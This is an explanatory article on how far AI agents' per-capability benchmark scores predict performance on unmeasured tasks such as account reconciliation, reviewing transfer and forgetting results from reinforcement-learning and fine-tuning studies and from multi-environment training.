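# Transfer of AI agent capabilities to unmeasured tasks, and what separate capability scores show

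## What a capability score says about tasks that were not run

An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task through a sequence of actions, observing the result of each one before choosing the next. Most current agents use a large language model, a program that learned to continue text, and other software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers and outside testers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking the results. They often publish per-capability scores, which are results labelled with a single capability such as coding, web search or planning. People use agents for many tasks that no benchmark contains, and must decide how far to rely on the published scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation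 gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

Suppose an agent scores 78% for coding, 64% for web search and 71% for planning, and a company wants it to reconcile the accounts at the end of each month, a task on which nobody has tested it. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of accountants' everyday work, defines reconciling accounts as tying two records together, finding where they differ, and explaining or correcting the differences. Suppose the company's ledger shows £48,200 in the bank, while the bank's statement shows £48,900. The bookkeeper finds a £750 cheque that a supplier has not yet cashed, which needs no correction, and a £50 bank fee missing from the ledger, which must be added. Real materials are messier, and *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts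 from bundles of source documents. A system must turn these into ledger entries that cite them, add the entries up into a balance sheet, and check the documents for contradictions.

### What the score belongs to

A capability is what an agent can do across a class of tasks. Nobody observes it directly; testers infer it from results. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this inference always presupposes some theory of what being capable at a task means, and that most evaluations leave the theory unstated. The usual one is the simplest, which psychologists call classical test theory. It treats a score φ as the sum of a true score θ and a random error ε,

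φ = θ + ε,

where the error averages out to zero. On that view 78% is a noisy but unbiased reading of how well the agent codes. Jo and Wilson object that language models also make errors of another sort. Changing the settings or the surrounding instructions can shift results systematically, and adding more questions to the test does not remove a shift of that kind.

Some of those shifts come from the software around the model. An agent acts in an environment, a simulated or real setting with its own observations, actions and rules. For the coding score, this might be a copy of a software project; for the accounts, it would be an accounting package, a mailbox and a folder of invoices. The harness is the software between the model and the environment that sets the model's instructions, tools, action format and limits. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth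 Getting Right* (2026), an agent is commonly defined as a model plus a harness. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that testing an agent means testing both together. An agent can know the answer and still fail. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds the right fix for a bug and then mishandles the command line. The invented agent's 78% was therefore scored with one model in one harness, and the company may well run the model in a different one.

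### Three inferences between the score and the ledger

Drawing a conclusion about the company's accounts from the three scores takes three inferences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), gives most of the conditions these inferences must meet. The paper draws on validity theory, the part of psychology that studies what can be concluded from a test result. It also borrows that theory's comparison of such an argument to a bridge, which can become impassable if a single span fails.

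The smallest step beyond a coding test is to other coding questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this inference generalization and give three conditions that together suffice for it: the test questions are independent of the agent, which they are not if they appeared in its training data; they are independent random draws from one population of questions; and there are enough of them. Only the last is easy to check. With 200 questions, a score of 78% has a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 200), or about 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% margin is roughly six points either way. The other two conditions can fail unnoticed. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, which the researchers attributed to subtle differences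 in how they had collected them, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Scores are therefore a more reliable guide to which of two agents codes better than to how often either will succeed.

Suppose the 71% planning score comes from puzzles about stacking blocks. Deciding in what order to close a company's books is also planning in the ordinary sense, but the test contained nothing like it. Whether the score applies to that task depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the capability in its name. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about any particular mathematics benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can file their taxes.

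Freiesleben and Zezulka set empirical and conceptual conditions for this step. Empirically, results must hold up on other tasks, data and marking rules that are also labelled as planning. Conceptually, the tasks must capture what is essential to planning and cover its range, and the marking must reflect what planning well means. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the capability, as the block puzzles do, or by rewarding something irrelevant, such as skill with a peculiar answer format. The second fault is hard to detect from a single score, but it does occur. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that benchmarks with a common format sometimes correlate more strongly with each other than benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept.

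Two tests of accounting can measure very different abilities. Benchek and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams when its prompt included ten examples. In 2026 they gave nine much newer models 160 tasks of the kind a staff accountant does, set in ten fictional companies with spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting software. Experts wrote pass-or-fail criteria for each task. The best model met 56.4% of the criteria on average, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right on all eight attempts. The exams and the tasks were scored differently, so the size of the drop means little, but a reader who took "85% at accounting" as a measure of how well a model could do the job would have been badly misled.

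The longest inference is from measured capabilities to one that nobody measured. Coding, search and planning share no name with reconciliation, so something else has to connect them to it. One possible connection is an account of which skills the unmeasured task needs and how they combine. Jo and Wilson describe cognitive diagnostic models, a family of models from educational testing that makes this account explicit. In these models, each test-taker either has or lacks each skill. A test-taker equipped for a question answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. One who is not equipped still answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut. Being equipped means having every listed skill under an "and" rule, or at least one of them under an "or" rule.

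If reconciliation follows the "or" rule, the invented agent's coding score is encouraging, because a good coder can write a script to match the transactions. Under the "and" rule, good scores for coding, search and planning only rule out three possible causes of failure, and the agent can still fail because it lacks an untested fourth skill, such as knowing the rules of bookkeeping. The "and" rule looks closer to the truth here. A script can quickly find the £700 difference between ledger and statement, but it takes some accounting knowledge to see that the fee calls for a new entry and the cheque does not. The failures that Benchek and colleagues examined fit this reading fairly well. Among the three best models, faulty reasoning made up 59% to 79% of the failures they labelled. Problems with gathering information and following instructions together made up about a quarter, and a web-search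 score bears mostly on that smaller share.

Few tasks have a tested list of the abilities they require, and Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that there is yet a theory of language models' abilities good enough to supply one. Most arguments about unmeasured tasks therefore rest on other kinds of evidence.

### Transfer and score prediction

Transfer is the change that training on one task causes in performance on another. An example is the claim that an agent which learned to code well will have picked up habits, such as checking totals before moving on, that also help with ledgers. Score prediction means estimating an agent's score on one set of tasks from its scores on others, without any claim about what caused any of them. Someone who says only that agents with high coding scores are usually good at bookkeeping too is making this kind of prediction.

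Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers or sequences of actions, while in reinforcement learning the agent tries actions itself and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The difference matters for new tasks because, as *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) explains, a model that imitates an expert learns the expert's path but not why it was good or what to do when no example fits. Developers call tasks held-in when they come from the environments or domains used in training, and held-out when they come from others. Most real use is held-out. As *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) points out, developers often train general-purpose agents on a narrow set of environments and deploy them across far broader ones.

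Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example of transfer in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They used reinforcement learning to train a small model in a simulated web shop, and its score there rose from 15.3 to 87.9. Its score on household tasks in a simulated home, which it was not trained on, rose from 13.2 to 23.1.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested score prediction on 96 configurations of leading models, using their scores on twelve benchmarks. Zhu hid one benchmark's scores for a fifth of the models at a time and estimated them from the scores on the other eleven. No agents were trained, and the method relies on the strong correlation between scores on different benchmarks.

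In symbols, write S_B for a score on task B. Transfer from A to B compares one agent with itself:

T(A→B) = S_B(after training on A) − S_B(before training on A).

It can be positive, zero or negative, and it is a clean measure only if the harness and everything else stay the same. Score prediction compares many agents with one another and asks for the expected value of S_B among agents with a given S_A:

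E[S_B | S_A = a].

How well a coding score predicts a bookkeeping score doesn't determine how much training on code improves bookkeeping, or vice versa. Newer models tend to do better on all of Zhu's benchmarks, so a coding score can predict a bookkeeping score very well even if training on code does nothing for bookkeeping. But if every developer trained equally hard on code, all agents might have nearly the same coding score. That score then couldn't be used to predict which agents are better at bookkeeping, even if the training had helped them all with it a great deal.

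The company has a finished agent and doesn't plan to train it, so it is asking for a prediction. It still has reason to ask how the agent was trained, because a forecast holds for agents like those it was based on. Suppose the developer of this hypothetical agent had spent the last months of training on coding tasks that closely resembled the benchmark. The coding score would rise, but bookkeeping would improve much less, because narrow training often transfers weakly. A forecast based on ordinary agents would then overestimate the agent's bookkeeping performance.

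### Separate scores, one number, or a new test

An overall score combines results from several capabilities or benchmarks into one number. When should testers report these results separately, when should they publish one number, and when is neither enough?

If capabilities rise and fall together, a single score loses little information and is less noisy than separate scores because it draws on more tasks. By Zhu's standard, a separate column is warranted only if it measures something the single score does not. The results of Benchek and colleagues show why this standard is hard to apply. Over all 160 tasks, Muse-Spark-1.1 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol, by 52.6% of criteria to 51.5%. On the 61 reconciliation tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol was ahead, by 55.3% to 52.8%. A company that only wants its accounts reconciled would look at the reconciliation scores, but chance could easily produce a 2.5-point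 difference on 61 tasks, so the separate score may only add noise to the choice.

Changing the report's format would not solve the problem for the company with the invented agent, because an average of 78, 64 and 71 contains no more information about bookkeeping than the three separate scores do. The company also needs to know how often the work will be wrong, which it can't learn from a ranking of agents. Even if the 78% success rate carried over to the accounts unchanged and each month's result were independent, the chance of a year without a failed month would be 0.78^12, or about 5%.

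The company could build a test from its own past reconciliations, since it already knows the answers. Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start for a team building its own tests. With 30 tasks, a score of 78% still has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. A test of that size could show that an agent cannot do the work at all, but it would hardly be enough to choose between two agents that can do most of it.

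## How training on one kind of task changes performance on others

To measure transfer among several environments, researchers train copies of one model, each in a different environment, and then test every copy in every environment. The results form a transfer matrix with one row for each training environment and one column for each test environment. The cell in row A and column B holds the transfer T(A→B).

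Cells on the diagonal, where A and B are the same environment, are held-in results, and all the others are held-out. Excluding the diagonal cell, a row's average measures how much training in that environment helps in the others, and a column's average measures how much training in the others helps in that one. Researchers call a negative cell negative transfer, and they also call it forgetting when the agent loses an ability it had before.

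### Small average gains across five environments

Xi and colleagues, whose web-shop experiment was the earlier example of transfer, filled in such a matrix for two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used five text-based environments. In WebShop the agent looks for a product that fits a description, in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine, and in TextCraft it makes items from the game Minecraft. In ALFWorld it does household tasks in a simulated home, and in BabyAI it finds and moves objects in a grid world.

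They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task eight times and earns a reward R_i for each attempt. Training compares every attempt with the rest of its group,

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and makes the actions in attempts with a positive A_i more likely. If all eight attempts fail, there is nothing to compare, and the agent learns almost nothing from that task.

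The matrix below shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The top row gives scores before training, and the other rows give changes in points, with held-in cells in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
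| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |

The five held-in gains average 41.5 points and the 20 held-out changes average 3.4, about a twelfth as much. The agents did more than memorise their training tasks. When Xi and colleagues trained the same model only on the easier half of WebShop, its score on the harder half rose from 17.4 to 77.5. But little of what it learned about shopping in WebShop was useful in other environments.

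The held-out mean gain of 3.4 points depends heavily on BabyAI, where scores rose after every kind of training, by 10.6 points on average. Without BabyAI, the mean gain is only 1.7 points. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft gain easily because they require little background knowledge. ALFWorld and SearchQA accept only strictly valid actions and give little feedback. For example, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command.

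Transfer can also be mostly one-way. Training on SearchQA raised WebShop scores by 18.5 points, more than it raised SearchQA scores, while training on WebShop raised SearchQA scores by 2.1. In an example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got many irrelevant products. The agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item.

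In the BabyAI row, the held-out mean of −3.2 hides gains in TextCraft and ALFWorld and a large loss in WebShop, where the agent's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the loss to a peculiarity of BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. In their account, the agent came to depend on the list and could no longer work out valid actions without one. This can't fully explain the loss, because the 3-billion-parameter model had the same training and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Its ALFWorld score fell instead, from 13.2 to 4.5.

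Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. They report little forgetting, and their scores support this. The second round of training lowered scores in the first environment by about two points on average. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA. Compared with training in the second environment alone, training in another environment first lowered the second environment's score by 2.3 points on average and raised it in only five of the 20 pairs. Their claim that the second environment usually did as well or better is therefore too generous. Training on a random mixture of all five environments gave about the same results as training on them in sequence, with a good balance between them, but it left no environment held out to test transfer.

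### Losses after training elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues ran a similar experiment for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* and found mostly losses. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, in four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory).

Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall, and reinforcement learning in SciWorld had almost no successes to reward. The team therefore prepared two starting models. They trained the "WebShop start" with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which brought its success rate there to 34.4%. They trained the "warm-up start" with supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with a smaller number of the first model's own attempts in ALFWorld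 and WebShop.

When training started from the WebShop checkpoint, training in ALFWorld raised the ALFWorld success rate by 47.2 points but lowered the WebShop rate from 34.4% to 15.2%. Training in Sokoban lowered the WebShop rate to 15.0%, and further training in WebShop lowered the ALFWorld rate from 25.8% to 10.8%. The six changes in held-out environments, meaning those not used in that round of training, averaged −9.5 points, though two were very small gains. When training started from the warm-up checkpoint, all 12 held-out scores fell, by about 4.4 points on average, while scores in the training environments rose by 20 to 61 points.

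Among agents trained from the warm-up start, those trained in SciWorld kept the most of their other abilities, followed by those trained in Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues link this order to two properties of the environments. The first, state information richness, is how much an agent must take in at each step. They measured it by average observation length, which was about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld and between 2,800 and 3,200 in the other three. The second, planning complexity, is how hard it is to put together a long plan. They estimated it as the average number of steps over 128 attempts, counting each failed attempt as the maximum of 50. The averages were 33.9 in WebShop, 42.0 in ALFWorld, 43.5 in SciWorld and 44.0 in Sokoban.

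Four environments are too few to choose confidently between explanations, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The planning measure also ranks the four environments in the same order as the starting model's failure rates, so it may reflect how hard a task was for this model rather than how much planning the task needs. Liu and colleagues checked one simpler explanation, that agents trained in Sokoban forgot less because they had learned less. Doubling the training raised the held-in gain in Sokoban from 36 to 68 points, and Sokoban still ranked ahead of ALFWorld and WebShop.

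They then tested the effect of information richness by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in half of the training attempts, such as advertisements in WebShop or useless objects in ALFWorld. The tasks and rewards stayed the same. For ALFWorld training from the WebShop start, the added text raised success in WebShop from 15.2% to 23.8% but lowered success in Sokoban from 14.0% to 11.2%. Total held-out success from the WebShop start rose by 20%, 22% and 30% for training in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban. The paper prints higher percentages for these runs, but they do not follow from its own scores and formula. From the warm-up start, the gains were 7%, 33% and 6%. This is better evidence than the ranking because only the text changed, but it specifically supports the value of practice at ignoring distractions. The added text also only reduced the losses, since 14 of the 15 held-out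 scores stayed below those of the starting model.

It is less clear whether training transfers better between similar tasks. Liu and colleagues found that training in ALFWorld led to a score of 10.0% on SciWorld, while training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, led to 13.0%, even though ALFWorld's tasks look much more like SciWorld's. *State2State* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on SciWorld tasks transferred only to a limited degree to ALFWorld.

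Yet similarity between tasks mattered considerably in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which reports how training a 4-billion-parameter model in one of six social environments changed its scores in the others. The two largest transfers were between Craigslist and Marketplace, which both involve haggling over price. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. The agent trained on Marketplace scored 0.838 on its own task, but its average change over the other five environments was about zero. Because that average includes the gain on Craigslist, scores in the other four must have fallen slightly on average. Transfer seems to depend more on whether two tasks are done in a similar way than on whether they share a subject.

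Supervised warm-up on data that included WebShop but not Sokoban reduced later forgetting of WebShop and increased forgetting of Sokoban. After training in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell by 56% for agents that began from the WebShop start, but by only 11% for those that began from the warm-up start. After training in WebShop, success in Sokoban held steady for agents from the WebShop start, at 12.5% before and 12.8% after, but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% for those from the warm-up start.

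Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that had to act without first writing out their reasoning. This often did no harm in the training environment, and in ALFWorld, success from the WebShop start rose from 73% to 77%. But most held-out scores were lower, and agents trained in ALFWorld succeeded in WebShop only about 1% of the time from either start. Agents trained in WebShop did better in Sokoban without reasoning, though. The comparison lacks scores for the starting models with reasoning switched off, so part of the loss may come from testing without reasoning rather than from the training.

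### Why one study found gains and the other losses

WebShop and ALFWorld appear in both studies, which allows a direct comparison of two cells. The changes are in points.

| Study and starting model | Trained in ALFWorld, tested in WebShop | Trained in WebShop, tested in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | +6.6 | +9.9 |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | +5.7 | −2.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, WebShop start | −19.2 | −15.0 |
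| Liu and colleagues, warm-up start | −7.8 | −4.9 |

The choice of environments therefore explains only part of the disagreement. It explains some of it because Liu and colleagues did not use BabyAI, which supplied most of the held-out gains for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The starting models probably matter more. Llama could hardly use WebShop until it had 20 steps of training there, so the fall from 34.4% to 15.2% is the loss of a skill it had only just acquired. Xi and colleagues' models had no such preparation but scored in every environment from the outset. The Qwen models may also have had more to learn that was useful in every environment. Liu and colleagues gave their agents a list of permitted actions in all four environments, whereas only BabyAI among Xi's five provides one. An agent without a list must learn to write valid commands, and that skill could help it in other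 environments too. Liu's agents got worse at WebShop even though they had a list, which is evidence against dependence on lists as a general cause of negative transfer.

The same training can raise scores on another task in one model family and lower them in another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model on identical mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Neither agent study varied the model, the starting point and the environments separately, so it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed to the disagreement between the studies. Each result in a transfer matrix depends on the model and its training history as well as on the pair of tasks.

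### Mathematics training and other subjects

There is more evidence on single-turn tasks, in which a model answers a question once without acting in an environment. Developers often train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers, and several groups have asked whether this also improves performance in other subjects.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning. Across 16 benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects used for training and fell by an average of 3.2 in the others. Individual results outside the training subjects ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Because these models differed in their training data and methods as well as their subjects, the researchers also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a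 single field: mathematics, code, or questions that require knowledge.

The copy trained on mathematics improved at programming, rising from 17.5% to 20.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Its score on legal questions stayed at about 58.5%, but its score on FinBench, a test of financial problems, fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. The copy trained on code also fell on FinBench, to 47.2%. A model's mathematics and coding scores can therefore rise while its answers about finance get worse, which is a problem for a company that hopes to infer bookkeeping ability from coding scores.

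Hu and colleagues conclude that the limits on transfer are much the same whatever the starting model. In the mathematics run described above, the gain in mathematics exceeded the change elsewhere by 4.9 points. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was 5.1 points. But outside mathematics, the first model lost 1.8 points and the second gained 1.4. That difference matters more than the similar gaps to anyone using the models for other work.

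In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 problems from each of six fields separately and tested them on all six. Mathematics, code and science improved after training in other fields. Logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved mainly after direct training. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models' original training included so much mathematics, code and science that almost any later practice brings that knowledge out, while less familiar fields need to be taught. If this is right, transfer depends on what the model already knows about the target task, and training in other fields will help least on some of the tasks that need it most. The held-out results are probably inflated, because the team kept the version from each training run with the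 best average over all the test tasks, including the held-out ones.

The choice of training problems within a subject also matters. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on harder mathematics, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME, a difficult competition, than after training on a mixture, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks.

### Imitation against reinforcement learning

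In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, the best-known comparison of training methods, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 published reasoning models. They found that gains in mathematics transferred to other tasks much better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated a larger model's correct worked solutions, while in reinforcement learning it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the answer was right.

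| Average score | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The two methods gave similar results in mathematics but very different ones in following precise instructions, shown in the last row. The model's score there fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after fine-tuning by imitation, but was 70.0 after reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues explain this by how far each method moved the model from its starting point. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next piece of text and grows as they differ. On the instruction-following test, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after a variant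 of the fine-tuning that used shorter solutions. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which puts less pressure on it to change how it writes about everything else. When asked to write a resignation email, the fine-tuned model repeatedly inserted "wait" and "alternatively", as if it were solving a problem.

The gains in the middle row need more caution. Most of them come from one planning test, on which the untrained model scored only 10.7 and both trained models scored above 65. Without that test, reinforcement learning raised the average by about 9.5 points and supervised fine-tuning by less than one. The starting model had learned to continue text but not to answer questions, and a score as low as 10.7 may partly reflect trouble with the form of the answer. The problem is worse in the "transferability index" that Huan and colleagues use for their main comparison:

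TI = 100 × (mean relative gain on other tasks) / (mean relative gain in mathematics).

A rise from 10.0 to 28.2 on one conversation test counts as a 182% gain, so a few tests with low starting scores can dominate the index.

Later work weakens the rule but doesn't overturn it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that fine-tuning on mathematics made Gemma-3 worse at everything else tested, while Qwen3 improved on knowledge and planning but got worse on the other tests. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting, and how much depended on the model, the data and the test. The training method is therefore useful evidence about whether an agent has kept its other skills. Training it to imitate a narrow set of solutions puts those skills at greater risk, but reinforcement learning can also damage them.

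### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies deploy as agents. Xi and colleagues tested two sizes of model and found almost the same mean change on held-out tasks, 3.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 3.4 at 7 billion. But in six of the 20 pairings of a kind of training with a held-out task, the change had opposite signs in the two models. The average effect of training may therefore carry over to a larger model even when the effect of one kind of training on one task does not.

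Single-turn studies have used somewhat larger models. Cheng and colleagues found very similar patterns at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues compared small and large members of several model families, up to 32 billion parameters, and found no clear trend towards better transfer as size increased. In some families the starting model changed along with the size, which weakens the comparison.

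*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. Reinforcement learning on command-line data alone raised the model's scores by 14.2 points for command-line work, 11.5 for software engineering, 11.8 for search and 5.0 for calling other tools. The gains in the other three fields averaged two-thirds of the command-line gain, compared with a twelfth in Xi's matrix. However, the model was predicting how an environment would respond to an action, not acting as an agent, and this task was the same in all four fields. The Qwen team concludes that the model learned how environments behave in general. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so they could also come from learning the prediction task itself.

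Experiments on small models show that a positive average can hide a severe loss, and that an agent can lose a skill while training on something else. They don't show how large these effects are in a frontier agent, or which tasks they affect. Frontier models start with far more knowledge, which on Cheng's hypothesis should make transfer easier, but they also have more skills to lose. Their developers also train them on many kinds of task together. In one open recipe that does this, *Rufus-Air* (2026), training on about 2,000 tasks in synthetic tool-use environments raised scores on two separate tool-use benchmarks by 7.8 and 9.8 points, while scores in mathematics, science and code held steady or rose modestly.

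## What training on many tasks adds

The agents in the transfer matrices above mostly practised in one environment at a time, but developers of general-purpose agents train them in many environments together, hoping that varied practice will prepare them for tasks they have never seen. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can add practice by collecting more attempts at the same tasks, writing more tasks for the same environment, or building more environments, and that only new environments change the rules.

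By their definition, two environments differ only as far as an agent could notice. Write z for the record of what an agent does and observes, and π for a way of choosing actions. The distance between environments E and E′ is then

d(E, E′) = max over π of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′)),

where D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Two online shops that run on different code but look and behave identically have a distance of zero. The measure also grows when only the product names change, though, so a large distance need not mean that there is anything new to learn. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents will adapt to new rules only if they practise under many different ones. Theirs is a position paper, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

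### Unseen levels and unseen games

Much of the early evidence comes from agents that play video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, 16 simple games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new levels. Every agent trained for 200 million time steps, so they differed only in the number of training levels. In almost every game, agents with few training levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

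In another test, the agents always met the levels in the same order, and the game ended at the first failure. They learned to get through the first several levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The number of levels needed depends on how much they vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simpler grid worlds, while Procgen needed more than 10,000.

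A new Procgen level keeps the game's rules, controls and goal. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) used XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the goals as well as the terrain. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as being near, seeing or holding something, with "and", "or" and "not". About 200 such conditions are enough for more than 10^37 different two-player games. The team kept some games out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

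The trained agent earned at least some reward on every held-out test task that a person could solve, which is a low bar. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task often improved its score dramatically, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. The held-out games had much in common with the other games. In XLand, hide and seek consists of the goals "see the opponent" and "do not let the opponent see you", which use the same kinds of condition as the other games, and the controls and physics never change. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can recombine familiar parts, but little evidence about how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

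*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a single network that learned by imitation to do hundreds of tasks, from playing Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm. The researchers held out four tasks and tested Gato on each only after fine-tuning it on a limited number of demonstrations. They compared versions with different earlier training. On two tasks, balancing a pole and a simulated assembly job, the version with the broadest earlier training did best. On a third, collecting apples in a 3D maze, earlier training on tasks from the same family brought the score close to the maximum, and wider training added no visible benefit. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do better than all the others, including one that had learned from other Atari games.

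Training on many tasks can also help an agent learn a new task that it fails at first. *Kinetix* (2024) describes an agent trained on randomly generated physics puzzles and then tested on held-out levels. At first, the agent could not solve the hard versions of two well-known hopping and walking tasks. After further training it completed them competently, which an agent trained from scratch could not do consistently. On one other level, the broadly trained agent learned more slowly than the one trained from scratch.

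Google DeepMind's SIMA comes closer to a test on a wholly unseen game. It sees the screen, receives a written instruction, and uses a keyboard and mouse as a person would. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the SIMA team trained agents on all but one of its video games and tested them on the one left out. On average, these agents did nearly as well as specialists trained only on that game. However, an agent trained on all the games clearly beat the specialists, so they were not a high standard.

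SIMA 2 (2025) is built on Google's Gemini language model. It followed instructions better than the first SIMA in two games that its developers had kept out of its training, ASKA (a Viking survival game) and MineDojo (a research version of Minecraft). Gemini may already have had information about these games, since the web contains a great deal of writing about Minecraft, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from practice in other games.

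### Hundreds of tool environments

Language-model agents always have such background knowledge, and the first attempts to train them on several tasks showed how much transfer depends on it. *AgentTuning* (2023) found that fine-tuning on agent tasks alone greatly improved held-in scores but carried over poorly to held-out tasks. Mixing in general instructions largely solved this problem. In the smaller models, though, the mixture improved held-out scores barely more than general instructions alone.

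Later projects added far more environments. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, describes 1,978, built largely automatically by language models. Each has a database and tools for reading or changing it, and there are 19,822 tools in all. To measure the effect of scale, the team trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested them in four domains: database work, web search, tool use over several turns, and customer service for an airline. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, and progress slowed after that.

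The zero-environment figure matches the scores of the untrained Qwen3-8B model, so the 20-point rise includes the effect of training at all, as well as the effect of variety. Half of the rise comes from web search, which went from 7.0% to 47.0%. The other three domains gained about 13 points on average. An untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored only 4.0% on web search, below the smaller model's 7.0%, which suggests that the low starting scores partly reflect trouble using the search tool.

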